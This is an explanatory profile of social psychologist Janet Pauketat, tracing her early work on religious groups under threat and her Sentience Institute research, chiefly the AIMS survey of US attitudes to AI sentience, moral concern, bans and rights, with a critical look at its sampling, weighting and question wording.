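# Janet Pauketat: from social psychology to research on digital minds

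## Who is Janet Pauketat, and what did she study before AI?

Janet V.T. Pauketat is a social psychologist who studies how people perceive AI systems and whether they think such systems deserve moral concern. She is a research fellow at the Sentience Institute, a small nonprofit think tank. Her research is about digital minds, which are AI systems that have, or appear to have, mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency. Much of the interest in digital minds concerns sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, including good and bad experiences such as pleasure and pain. Pauketat studies what people believe about AI sentience and how those beliefs relate to their attitudes, not whether any machine is sentient.

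Her best-known work is probably the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the institute has repeated with US adults since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presented it as the first nationally representative survey data on sentient AI, and Sentience Institute (2024) notes that *New Scientist* has discussed it. She also led *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025), which used the survey to study how people imagine a future in which sentient AI is widespread, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Manoli and Anthis, 2026), which used experiments.

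Before she studied AI, Janet Pauketat studied groups of humans. Her Sentience Institute staff biography, *Janet Pauketat*, lists a Master of Research from the University of St Andrews and a PhD in Psychological and Brain Sciences from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Her graduate research examined how social and cultural surroundings shape behaviour, and whether a sense of global citizenship widens people's moral concern. She then studied collective emotions in social movements as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton. She also worked with researchers at the National University of Singapore on the values behind attitudes to immigration.

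The biography gives no dates, but other records narrow them down. UC Santa Barbara's *Dissertation Public Lecture* notice (2017) lists her lecture on 2 June 2017, and the university's *2010s PHD Recipients* names her without giving a year, so she most likely finished her PhD in 2017. By September 2019 she was publishing from Princeton. Her earliest dated work for the Sentience Institute is a post of 8 August 2021, though she may have joined some months earlier.

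### A study of religious people under threat

In an early paper, *Group-based meta-emotion and emotion responses to intergroup threat* (2020), Pauketat, Diane Mackie and Nicole Tausch studied how religious people react when a hostile group attacks religion. The paper's subjects (threat, groups, and guesses about what others feel) come up again in Pauketat's work on AI. Mackie works at Santa Barbara and Tausch at St Andrews, the two universities where Pauketat trained.

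Their central idea was group-based meta-emotion, which is what members of one group think another group feels towards them. Suppose a churchgoer reads a blog post that calls believers moral fanatics. She concludes that the writer feels contempt for people like her, which makes her angry enough to post a comment. Psychologists already knew that threats from another group make people angry and inclined to retaliate. The new claim was that the reader's guess about the writer's feelings is a step between the threat and that reaction.

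For Study 1, the team recruited 341 people, of whom 176 were British and 165 identified as Latinx or Hispanic and lived in various parts of the world. The advertisements asked for religious people, but 15% of participants reported no religion; 64% were Christian. Each participant first unscrambled sets of words into phrases. The words suggested belonging ("we, cohesive, are, attached") for about a third of participants, solitude for another third, and nothing in particular for the rest. The researchers used this task to vary group salience, meaning how prominent a person's group membership is in a given situation. Half the participants then read a statement by an invented anti-religious group, which described religion as a baseless belief system that lets believers force fanatical values on others. The other half read a neutral definition of religion by an invented group of philosophers.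 The researchers assigned both the words and the texts at random.

On a scale from 1 to 7, readers of the attack rated its authors' disgust and contempt for religious groups at 4.29, compared with 2.19 among readers of the neutral text. They were also angrier (2.66 against 1.77) and more willing to respond, for example by writing a complaint (2.91 against 2.18), though even they were only mildly angry on average. The threat affected perceptions most and willingness to respond least. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation the threat accounts for once the other factor is set aside, was .28 for perceived disgust and contempt, .09 for anger and .05 for willingness to respond. The first figure may be large because anyone who understands a text that calls believers fanatics will find some contempt in it.

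The word task had a much smaller effect. People who unscrambled group words were angrier (2.51) than people who unscrambled solitary words (1.96), but neither group differed reliably from the control group, and group salience did not change how strongly people reacted to the threat. Pauketat and colleagues write in their discussion that group salience also raised meta-emotions, but their test did not find this effect (p = .249).

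Study 2 separated symbolic threats, which are conflicts of values and beliefs, from realistic threats, which endanger a group's resources, safety or power. The participants were 431 Americans, 85% of them Christian, who had described themselves as religious in an earlier, unconnected screening and so did not know why the researchers had picked them. Some read about 800 buses carrying the message that God probably does not exist, a campaign modelled on a real one in London. Others read about a bill, modelled on one in Québec, to stop public employees such as police officers and teachers from wearing crosses, headscarves or skullcaps. They also read about efforts to cut public money for religious schools. The control group read about a plan to revive traditional controlled burning in forests.

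| Average rating in Study 2 (1 to 7) | Symbolic threat | Realistic threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust and contempt that participants thought the campaigners felt | 4.44 | 4.22 | 2.49 |
| Own anger | 3.93 | 3.99 | 1.88 |
| Own disgust and contempt | 3.83 | 3.57 | 1.95 |
| Own shame | 2.43 | 2.44 | 1.81 |
| Willingness to respond to the campaigners | 2.93 | 3.85 | 2.42 |
| Willingness to support opposition to such campaigns | 3.19 | 3.79 | 2.50 |

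Both threats stirred similar feelings, but the proposed restrictions made people more willing to respond than the bus adverts did. The adverts did not differ reliably from the forest text on general willingness to respond. The control text, about controlled burning, makes the comparison slightly less clear because it has nothing to do with religion. The differences in the table may therefore mix the effect of a threat with the effect of reading about religion. Study 1 does not have this problem because its neutral text was about religion.

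The researchers also tried a different way of making religious identity salient. Half the participants answered questions about their religion and wrote down why it mattered to them before reading the text; the other half did so at the end. The reminder mostly made no difference, but it lowered anger at the bus adverts from 4.57 to 3.30, the opposite of what the team had predicted for group salience in Study 1. They suggest that religion may calm people when someone attacks their core beliefs, or that the effect may be specific to American Christians.

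Pauketat and colleagues regard the chain from threat to response as their key contribution. A threat leads people to think that the other group despises them, that thought feeds their own anger, disgust or shame, and the feeling makes them want to act. To estimate the chain they used a sequential mediation model, which multiplies three regression coefficients:

indirect effect = a × d × b

Here a is how much the threat raises the perceived emotion, d is how strongly the perceived emotion predicts a person's own emotion, holding the threat constant, and b is how strongly that own emotion predicts willingness to respond, holding both the threat and the perceived emotion constant. If any of these coefficients is zero, their product is zero. In Study 1 the product for anger was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.20). It is negative only because "no threat" was coded with the higher number.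 In Study 2 the product was 0.54 for the symbolic threat and 0.48 for the realistic one, and again the intervals excluded zero.

The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the threat itself. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the attack, so it caused the average differences between the groups, but they only measured who saw contempt in it and who got angry. A devout person might see more contempt and feel more anger without one causing the other. Or the anger might come first and lead the reader to see contempt. When the team reversed the order in the model, it failed for anger and for disgust and contempt, though shame showed a very small effect. That helps somewhat, but two models fitted to the same correlations cannot establish which feeling came first, and participants rated the other group's feelings before their own only in Study 2.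 The researchers concede that they cannot make causal claims about this step, though elsewhere they write of meta-emotions "shaping" emotions. An experiment could test the link directly by telling some participants that the other group felt contempt and telling others that it did not.

Pauketat's other paper from this period proposes a theoretical framework and reports no new experiment. In *Emotion in Cultural Dynamics* (2020), Kashima, Coman, Pauketat and Vincent Yzerbyt argued that emotion helps decide which ideas and practices a population passes on and keeps, and that culture shapes emotion in turn. They described an emotion as a "complete information package". Anger about stalled climate policy, for instance, contains a judgement of the situation, a bodily sensation and a readiness to act. A friend who sees the red face and clenched fist can infer much of this and predict what comes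 next.

### The Sentience Institute

According to Ladak (2021), in *2021 End of Year Summary*, the institute focused on farmed animals when it launched in 2017, because the problem seemed important, neglected and open to progress. It added artificial sentience only in late 2020. The institute was still tiny in 2021, when it had spent $109,825 by late November and estimated that one more researcher would cost around $60,000 a year.

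The moral circle links chickens to computer programs. It is the boundary between beings that a person or society grants moral consideration and those it does not. Moral consideration means treating a being's interests as mattering for their own sake. Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* traces the idea to the historian W.E.H. Lecky in 1869 and credits the philosopher Peter Singer with popularising it in 1981. It describes a set of rings, with full consideration at the centre and less towards the edge, but notes that the actual shape is irregular. Americans protect the bald eagle, for example, while giving most birds little thought. The institute wants every sentient being in the inner ring, whatever its species or the material its mind runs on. This would not mean treating them all alike, since their interests differ.

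The argument for including machines in the moral circle is largely about how many digital minds there could be. People could easily copy them in enormous numbers, including many too unlike humans to attract much sympathy. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez argue that a lack of moral consideration could harm an astronomical number of future beings, and that widening the circle should therefore be a priority. The strength of this argument depends on whether artificial sentience is possible and on how far anyone today can influence the distant future. The argument also means that the organisation measuring public concern for AI hopes to see that concern grow, which is a reason to look closely at how it words its questions.

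Four colleagues appear repeatedly in Pauketat's publications. Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist with affiliations at the University of Chicago and Stanford, co-founded the Sentience Institute and is first author of the main AIMS paper. Ali Ladak is a researcher at the institute with postgraduate degrees in economics and cognitive science. The institute's staff list describes Aikaterina Manoli, also a researcher there, as a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig. Jamie Harris did research for the institute while also working for Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit Harris co-founded, according to Sentientism's *Animal farming will end by the end of this century*.

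### Her stated views

Pauketat sets out her views most fully in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021), her first dated post for the institute. She writes as "we", Ladak and Harris edited the post, and Anthis was one of its reviewers, so her opinions are hard to separate from the institute's. She worries that sentient artificial beings may one day exist in vast numbers and that people will leave them outside the moral circle. She does not claim that any existing AI is sentient.

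Much of her reasoning relies on mind perception, the extent to which people attribute thoughts and feelings to another being, whether or not it has them. Studies she reviews found that people readily credit machines with memory and problem-solving but not with emotions. She thinks this matters because people tend to assume that a being without feelings cannot suffer, and have used that assumption to excuse mistreating animals and other humans. She also says it "seems likely" that substratism, giving a being less moral weight because its mind runs on non-biological material, works much like prejudice against other species, though she adds that researchers know little about it.

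Her background in social psychology shows most clearly where she discusses robots. She cites work suggesting that people relate to social robots, which are designed for regular interaction with humans, on the same principles as they relate to other human groups, so those who feel more positively towards robots are more willing to deal with them. Autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, is a harder case for her. In one study, people supported more rights for machines described as "fully autonomous", but in another, autonomous behaviour made robots seem more threatening and increased opposition to robotics research. She called for studies that would vary autonomy and sentience together, and later ran some.

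She also left open whether people have a limited amount of concern for nonhumans, in which case animals and machines might compete for it. She pointed out that invisible algorithms could come to outnumber social robots but receive far less concern, much as insects do compared with chimpanzees and elephants.

Pauketat (2026) takes a more urgent tone in *2025 End of Year Summary*. She describes a "radical social transformation" already under way, as people form social and emotional relationships with AI systems, and writes that the future well-being of all sentient beings depends on the norms that people set now. This is a conviction about the stakes that no survey could establish. Her current projects are more modest: substratism, beliefs about AI sentience, the influence of stories about AI, and whether the way people treat robots in Japan spills over to others. The institute was also still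 collecting data on attitudes to animal farming in 2025, and her biography mentions a study of formerly captive Asian elephants returning to the wild in Thailand.

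## What has the AIMS survey found, and how reliable are its figures?

The AIMS survey asks US adults whether AI systems can feel, how dangerous they might be and how people should treat them. Pauketat designed it in 2021 with Harris, Ladak and Anthis. She is first author of the institute's reports on the 2021, 2023 and 2024 waves, and she answers questions about the data. The main peer-reviewed summary covers the 2021 and 2023 waves. Anthis and colleagues presented it in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

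### How the survey works

Each wave uses a new sample, so the survey can show change in the population but not in any one person. The team preregisters every wave, publishing its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting or analysing the data, and posts the data and code publicly online. The 2021 preregistration has a small flaw because an updated sampling plan was approved just after data collection had ended. The team had changed the plan in December 2021 because some groups were hard to recruit.

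Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, describe the method in most detail. The market research company Ipsos recruited people to quotas for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. The researchers then weighted the answers by a procedure called raking. It adjusts everyone's weight until the sample matches the census on age, then on gender, and so on, and repeats the cycle until all six characteristics match at once. Unequal weights make the results noisier, and the design effect measures by how much:

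effective sample size = number of respondents ÷ design effect

In 2021 the design effect was 1.308, so 1,232 respondents gave about as much precision as 942 equally weighted ones. Later samples needed less correction, with design effects of 1.05 in the 2023 main wave and 1.07 in 2024. The margin of error for a percentage in each wave is about three points either way.

The questionnaire defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". It defined "robots/AIs" broadly enough to include virtual copies of human brains. It left "moral circle" and "welfare" undefined, and the researchers concede that some people may have misunderstood these terms.

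### What people answered

The table gives the share who agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs."

| Wave | When | Adults | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| 2023, main | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| 2023, supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 69% |
| 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |

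Pauketat wrote in January 2026 that the institute had run another wave and a supplement in 2025. She gave no results, and none seem to be public yet.

The share of people who think existing AI is sentient changed little between 2021 and 2024. In 2021, 18% said yes when asked whether "any robots/AIs that currently exist" are sentient, compared with about a fifth in 2023 and 17% in 2024. In 2024, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the first two waves. According to *Public opinion on AI safety*, the institute's online summary of the 2021 and 2023 waves, 10% of people in 2023 thought ChatGPT itself was sentient.

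Respondents were more willing to support sentient AIs in principle than to grant them legal rights. In 2021, 75% agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect", and 71% agreed in 2023. Only 48% agreed in 2021 that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle. In 2023, 38% agreed with "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs." About a quarter of the 2021 sample thought AI welfare was one of the most important social issues in the world, and few would consider joining a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. Support for animals and the environment was much higher on the same questions.

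All the agreement figures exclude people who chose "No opinion" and include those who chose "somewhat agree", which makes support look broader than it is. In 2021 an average of 15% of people had no opinion on the three questions about banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. If that average holds for the sentient AI question, the 58% who supported that ban were about 49% of everyone asked. The 38% who supported legal rights would be about 31% of everyone asked if as many people had no opinion in 2023 as on comparable questions in 2021.

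The forecasts of when sentient AI will arrive need even more care. The median guess fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 in 2023, though the change was not statistically significant. That median excludes everyone who thinks sentient AI will never exist, and it counts people who think it already exists as guessing zero years. When asked directly in 2021 whether AI could ever be sentient, 35% of respondents said yes, 24% said no and 42% were not sure. Yet the same respondents' average estimate of the chance of sentient AI within 100 years was 60%. Many people who are "not sure" will still give a number when asked for one. Pauketat and colleagues attributed the mismatch to how they framed the questions.

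### Has opinion changed?

ChatGPT was released between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, which makes them a natural before-and-after comparison. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 items and averages across the two years and found nine significant changes. In 2023, people felt more threatened by AI, thought that current AI was better at analytical thinking and felt more concern for animal-like companion robots. The institute's later summaries describe a larger shift, with significant increases in moral concern generally. The two accounts are compatible because the summaries rely on measures that average several questions. Averaging reduces random noise, and comparing fewer measures allows a less strict correction for the number of tests. For the individual questions, it is still fairer to say that opinion was mostly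 stable.

Support for a ban is probably an exception. It rose by about eight points between 2021 and 2024, while chance alone could produce a difference of roughly five points with samples of this size and the "No opinion" answers removed. The evidence is weaker for the first half of the rise. Anthis and colleagues report that the increase from 57.7% in 2021 to 61.5% in the 2023 main wave just missed statistical significance after they corrected for multiple tests.

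An earlier preprint of their paper gave 69% as the share who supported a ban in 2023. That figure (69.5% before rounding) comes from the supplement, which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) describe in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. The supplement used the same statement about a ban as the main wave, but the rest of its questionnaire concentrated on risk and safety, including whether AI could cause human extinction, and left most of the moral questions until later. The main survey opened with questions about how people should treat AI and how AI fits into society.

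The gap between the two 2023 figures is also eight points, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The supplement's questions about danger may have made people more likely to support a ban. But the supplement also ran a few weeks later, in a year of heavy news coverage of AI, so opinion may have changed in the meantime. People were not randomly assigned to the two questionnaires, which makes these explanations hard to separate. Either way, the supplement's 69% does not belong in a trend line with the main survey's 58%, 62% and 66%.

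Agreement with the statement also doesn't show why people want a ban. They might want to protect humans from sentient AI, or to prevent the creation of beings that could suffer. In 2021, caution about developing sentient AI did not correlate with moral concern for it, so support for a ban is poor evidence that people care about AI.

### The same questions on Prolific

In late 2024 the team gave the survey to a second sample of 1,510 US adults on Prolific, an online platform where researchers recruit paid study participants. In Prolific's *Case Studies*, Pauketat says that she has typically collected all her data there within 24 hours. Many psychologists use Prolific to study attitudes to AI, including Pauketat in her own experiments, so it matters whether its users answer as other Americans do.

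They often did not. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found significant differences on 82% of the items, even though they had paid for Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. Large samples can make small differences significant, so the sizes are more informative than the 82%:

| 2024 result | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
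| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Think sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Think it does not exist yet | 45% | 64% |
| Average mind attributed to current AI (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Average moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

The Prolific sample was more liberal, less religious and better educated than the main sample, with 51% holding at least a bachelor's degree compared with 39%. It was also poorer, with 6% reporting incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with more than a third of both the main sample and the census population. If these differences explain the different answers, researchers could adjust for them.

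To find out, the team used a method called Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two averages into an explained and an unexplained part. For each measured characteristic, it multiplies the difference between the samples by the characteristic's estimated effect on the answer:

explained gap = sum of (Ipsos average − Prolific average) × effect of the characteristic

On moral concern, the Prolific sample scored 0.43 points lower (2.51 versus 2.94). All the measured characteristics together explain 4.3% of that gap, or about 0.02 points. Some of them should have had the opposite effect. People who read and watch more about AI tend to express more moral concern for it, and the Prolific sample had more of this exposure, so that difference alone should have made it slightly more concerned. The problem was worse for mind perception, where adjusting for the measured differences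 would widen the gap from 5.0 points to about 7.2.

Something the researchers did not measure must account for the rest. The main sample scored higher on all six averages the team compared, both those that favour AI (such as concern for how people treat it) and those that do not (such as perceived threat). This may be partly because people on the commercial panels are more inclined to agree with any statement they read. Reversing the meaning of half the statements in a future wave would test this.

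### What weighting can and cannot correct

The comparison does not establish that the main sample is accurate. That sample came from iSay (an Ipsos panel), Dynata, Disqo and other commercial opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys in return for rewards. It is not a random sample of the whole population, so "nationally representative" here means that it matches the census on six characteristics.

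Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few people from the South. It uses the graduates in the sample to represent all graduates, which works only if graduates who join survey panels think about AI as other graduates do. If they are more curious about technology, or hurry through questionnaires, weighting does not remove the resulting bias, and the three-point margin of error does not include it. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2022) warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021*, the first release of the data, that recruitment had not fully balanced income and education, and recommended weighting for this reason.

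The main sample is still the better guide to the public, because the team matched it to the census on education and income, whereas it balanced the Prolific sample only on age, sex, race and ethnicity. This difference in weighting could explain some of the disagreement between the samples. In the comments on the forum version, *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, someone replying estimates that Ipsos costs 40–50% more than Prolific and takes about twice as long, but declines to say which sample is more accurate. Asking the same questions of a random sample of addresses would be the way to settle which is more accurate.

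### Could the institute's aims bias the results?

The institute behind the survey hopes to see concern for AI grow, but preregistration makes it harder for the institute, once it has seen the data, to pick an analysis that favors that result. The data are also open, so critics can run their own analyses.

Its researchers also published predictions before they saw any answers. For 77 results in the 2021 wave, they gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. According to *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, 53 results (69%) fell inside the ranges, 18 were higher than predicted and 6 were lower. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also predicted five results in March 2022, before the data came out, and underestimated support for a ban and for legal rights.

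These predictions suggest that the researchers were not simply finding what they expected. They are weaker evidence that the questionnaire was neutral, because wording that nudged people towards concern for AI would also produce surprisingly high concern. Many AIMS questions, including those on bans, respect and legal rights, ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, such as "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong." Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of content, and few want to appear to favour torture. Asking a long series of questions about sentient AI also implies that it is possible.

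Pauketat and colleagues raise these problems themselves. They reply that people also gave answers unfavourable to AI, saying that it was threatening and should be subservient to humans. But those questions were also statements to agree with, so a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern. Low agreement with other statements is better evidence that people were not agreeing with everything. Most people with an opinion rejected legal rights, and about three-quarters did not think AI welfare was a leading social issue. The objection applies most to the statements that are easiest to agree with, such as the one about treating sentient AI with respect, which 75% favoured.

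### Comparison with another survey

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults, recruited through Prolific, and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked about "subjective experience", a broader concept than sentience in AIMS because it covers perceiving the world as well as feeling pleasure and pain. None of the team works at the Sentience Institute, though Caviola has written a paper with Ladak.

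The two surveys broadly agree on moral concern. About 43% of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample thought society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake, compared with 91% each for animals and the environment. About 36% would give such AI some civil and political rights, and 48% would give it legal protection from harm. In AIMS, 38% supported "legal rights" for AI, which is close to the 36% figure, but the term could mean either civil and political rights or legal protection from harm.

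Beliefs about current AI are harder to compare because Dreksler and colleagues asked for a probability, while AIMS offers only "yes", "no" and "not sure". The median probability was 5% among the public and 1% among AI researchers. A quarter of the public gave 25% or more, and some of these people might answer "yes" in AIMS.

The clearest conflict with AIMS is over whether governments should ban AI with subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of the public agreed and 41% disagreed, and they note the contrast with AIMS. Much of the difference arises because their scale had a neutral midpoint and AIMS has none. The last column below excludes people who were neutral or did not know, which makes the figures more comparable with those from AIMS.

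| Public's view of AI with subjective experience | Agree | Disagree | Neither | Don't know | Agree, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | 21% | 7% | 43% |
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 31% | 19% | 9% | 57% |

Counted this way, support for a government ban is 43%, still well below the 57% that AIMS found on Prolific later that year. But 57% is also the share who thought developers should never build such systems. The match may be a coincidence, since only about 380 people answered each question. Still, the AIMS statement doesn't specify who would impose the "global ban", so some people who agree with it may object to the technology without wanting a government to prohibit it.

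## Why do some people grant AI more moral concern than others?

People who gave an opinion in the first AIMS wave were almost evenly split over whether sentient AIs belong in the moral circle. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) looked for the traits and beliefs behind this kind of disagreement. They recruited 300 Americans on Prolific and analysed the 283 who passed an attention check, who were mostly white, fairly young (34 on average) and liberal. The survey measured 16 possible predictors of moral concern for AI, many of them from research on how people treat other human groups and animals.

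### What predicted concern in 2022

Four predictors of moral concern for AI stood out: substratism, which the survey measured with statements such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans"; identifying as a science fiction fan ("I am glad to be a sci-fi fan"); positive emotions towards AI, such as respect, compassion and awe; and techno-animism, the belief that machines can have spirits or souls.

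Scholars have mostly discussed techno-animism in connection with Japan, where they trace it to Shinto beliefs and the development of humanlike social robots. Pauketat and Anthis knew of no earlier study that had measured it in adults, so they wrote their own statements, including "Artificial beings contain a spirit."

The table shows how strongly the four predictors were related to three outcomes. Each figure is a standardised regression coefficient (β), which gives the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on the predictor but alike on the factors the model holds constant.

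| Predictor | Excluding AI from fairness | Mind perceived in future AI | Breadth of moral circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | .48 | −.30 | −.18 |
| Techno-animism | −.38 | .28 | .02 |
| Science fiction fan identity | −.36 | .30 | .07 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | −.29 | .19 | .08 |
| Variance explained by the full model | 70% | 44% | 17% |

Substratism has the largest coefficient, but this is partly because the questions that measure it overlap with the outcome questions. Someone who agrees that artificial beings always count for less than humans is unlikely to also agree that "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too", which is one of the statements in the first outcome.

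The order in which predictors were added also affects the ranking. Pauketat and Anthis added them in stages, from demographics through general traits to emotions, and each coefficient comes from the stage at which its predictor was added. The coefficient for science fiction is therefore not adjusted for substratism or emotions, while the one for positive emotions is adjusted for all the other predictors. Emotions would probably look stronger if they had been added first.

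The last column measures how many kinds of beings a person includes in the moral circle, from relatives and refugees to chickens and coral reefs. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, none of the four factors reliably predicted this number, but global citizenship (β = .23) and a habit of thinking in abstract terms (β = .19) did. People with a broad moral circle were only slightly less likely to exclude AI from fairness (correlation of −.26).

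Threat mattered surprisingly little, given Pauketat's earlier work on religious people. Worries about jobs and safety (.06) and about human identity (.01) barely predicted the exclusion of AI from fairness. People answered the identity questions inconsistently, which may explain the weak result for identity. Pauketat and Anthis also suggest that the threat from AI may affect moral judgements only when something prompts it, such as an article about machines replacing workers. A preference for social hierarchy, which other research links to prejudice against animals, also made little difference, though this liberal sample scored low on it.

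These coefficients do not establish causes. Science fiction could teach people to sympathise with machines, as the researchers suggest, but people who already sympathise with machines may seek out science fiction. Experiments are better at separating such explanations. In a later experiment, Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient increased moral consideration for it.

### Eight measures, three dimensions

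"Moral concern for AI" could mean several things, and Pauketat and Anthis examined which of them are related. They ran an exploratory factor analysis, which identifies questions whose answers rise and fall together, on eight measures with a total of 38 questions. They compared solutions with one to six factors, found that six fitted best, and grouped the six into three broader dimensions.

| Dimension | What its questions asked about |
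|---|---|
| Mind perception | Emotions in present AI, emotions in future AI, and thinking in either |
| Psychological expansion | Where people place humans, animals, plants and machines in their moral circle |
| Practical consideration | Fairness towards AI, activism for AI rights, support for pro-AI policies, and the worth of future AI's feelings |

The researchers grouped the six factors into three by judging which belonged together, and they say the match is rough. Psychological expansion, for instance, combines a factor that covers mostly people and familiar animals with one that puts robots and AIs with apple trees. The robot and AI questions were also partly grouped with practical consideration, so including a machine in the moral circle may differ from including a refugee or a chimpanzee.

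The analysis left out a ninth measure, the only one to involve real money. Participants could give any part of a $2 bonus to one of five charities, and gave 29 cents on average. The best predictor of donations was avoiding some or all animal products. Since most of the money went to animal and wildlife charities, this result is weak evidence about moral concern for AI.

Answers also depended on whether people were asked about present or future AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the AI of 2021 an average of 36 for mind and future AI an average of 55. The difference was mainly in emotions, because people thought present and future AI had similar reasoning abilities. They also valued future AI's feelings more relative to human feelings, at 3.15 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.92 for present AI, though both ratings were below the midpoint. A survey that asks about "AI" without giving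 a date may therefore combine opinions about present and future AI.

Participants' moral concern for AI fell along a gradient, with no sharp divide between supporters and opponents. When the researchers sorted people by their answers, they found 63 with high concern, 110 in the middle and 110 with low concern. In an unplanned comparison, the youngest adults were more supportive of AI rights than the oldest, but only 22 participants were over 57.

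### Expectations of a world with sentient AI

Pauketat and colleagues examined several of the same predictors in their paper on world-making, using data from the 2,401 people in the first two AIMS waves. World-making is the production of the future through psychology, culture, engineering, policy and social interaction. The idea comes from Power and colleagues, who see imagining the future as the first stage of world-making. For example, if people expect AI to be subservient, they may pass laws now that keep it that way. The study measured these expectations but did not test whether people act on them.

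The survey asked people to imagine that sentient AI had become widespread and to rate six forecasts from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The table gives the average ratings and the coefficients for three beliefs. Anthropomorphism here means a tendency to credit machines with humanlike qualities such as consciousness and intentions.

| Forecast | Average | Mind perception | Techno-animism | Anthropomorphism |
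|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AIs as research subjects | 3.43 | .21 | .03 | .12 |
| Exploitation of AIs for labour | 3.25 | .15 | .09 | .13 |
| Importance of reducing the share of unhappy AIs | 3.05 | .20 | .15 | .21 |
| AI welfare as an important social issue | 2.94 | .20 | .20 | .21 |
| Need for advocacy for AI rights | 2.93 | .18 | .26 | .21 |
| Cruel treatment of AIs | 2.79 | .14 | .19 | .18 |

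All these coefficients are statistically significant except the .03 for techno-animism and research. People who saw more mind in today's AI expected more cruelty and exploitation but also saw more need for advocacy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that thinking of AIs as persons may help people foresee a bad future for them and want to prevent it, which makes sense because only something that can feel can be treated cruelly.

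The link between participants' beliefs and their forecasts may also reflect how they used the response scales. They answered the forecasts and all three belief measures on sliders, so anyone who tended to drag sliders to the right would score high on all of them. Perceived threat and support for bans, which used ordinary agree–disagree scales, barely predicted the forecasts. This tendency can't fully explain the link, because liberals, who were at the left end of the political slider, gave slightly higher ratings on all six.

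Anthropomorphism was a much better predictor here than in 2022, when it predicted only how much mind people saw in present AI and how much worth they saw in its feelings. The earlier measure also included questions about animals, such as how far a cheetah experiences emotions, whereas the AIMS version covers only machines. This makes the AIMS version very similar to mind perception, with which it correlates at .68. It correlates even more strongly with techno-animism (.75). The three columns of the table are probably better read as overlapping measures of one outlook than as three separate causes.

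The forecasts about research use, exploitation and cruelty predict what humans will do. Whether advocacy is "necessary", or reducing unhappiness "important", is at least partly a question about what humans should do. This difference may be why the full models explain 27% to 40% of the variation in answers about welfare, advocacy and unhappiness, but only 12% to 22% in the other three. It may also explain why older people were more likely to forecast that AI welfare would be an important issue, although the oldest people in the 2022 sample were less supportive of AI rights. They may have expected a public argument about AI welfare without themselves favoring rights for AIs.

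Threat matters far more for views on regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 AIMS supplement to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of both (β = .49 and .59), and people who trusted AI systems were less supportive (−.18 and −.16). Trust in government was almost unrelated to support for either policy on its own, but it predicted slightly more support (.16 and .12) when the model held other factors constant, including trust in AI and its makers. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation from these data. For example, people who already want a ban may come to see AI as riskier.

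### Measuring substratism

The word "substratism" is older than these papers. In *Word: substratism*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) found "anti-substratism" in a December 2017 tweet about a talk called "Can machines feel?" Pauketat and Anthis measured substratism with six statements from a 2021 study by Ladak and others. In *Substratism*, Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis and colleagues (2026), including Steve Loughnan and Matti Wilks, developed a fuller scale in five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. Their definition covers an AI's whole physical form, not only the material its mind runs on.

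The first study began with a large pool of statements. The answers fitted a single dimension, so the researchers could cut the pool to eight items and combine them into one score. In the next two studies, they confirmed this structure with new participants and compared the scores with other attitudes. Substratism was related to perceived threat from AI and to how people interact with AI, but had little or no relation to other prejudices or their usual underlying causes. Similarly, in the 2022 survey, substratism correlated at only .16 with a preference for social hierarchy. These findings fit poorly with Pauketat's 2021 suggestion that substratism works much like prejudice against other species.

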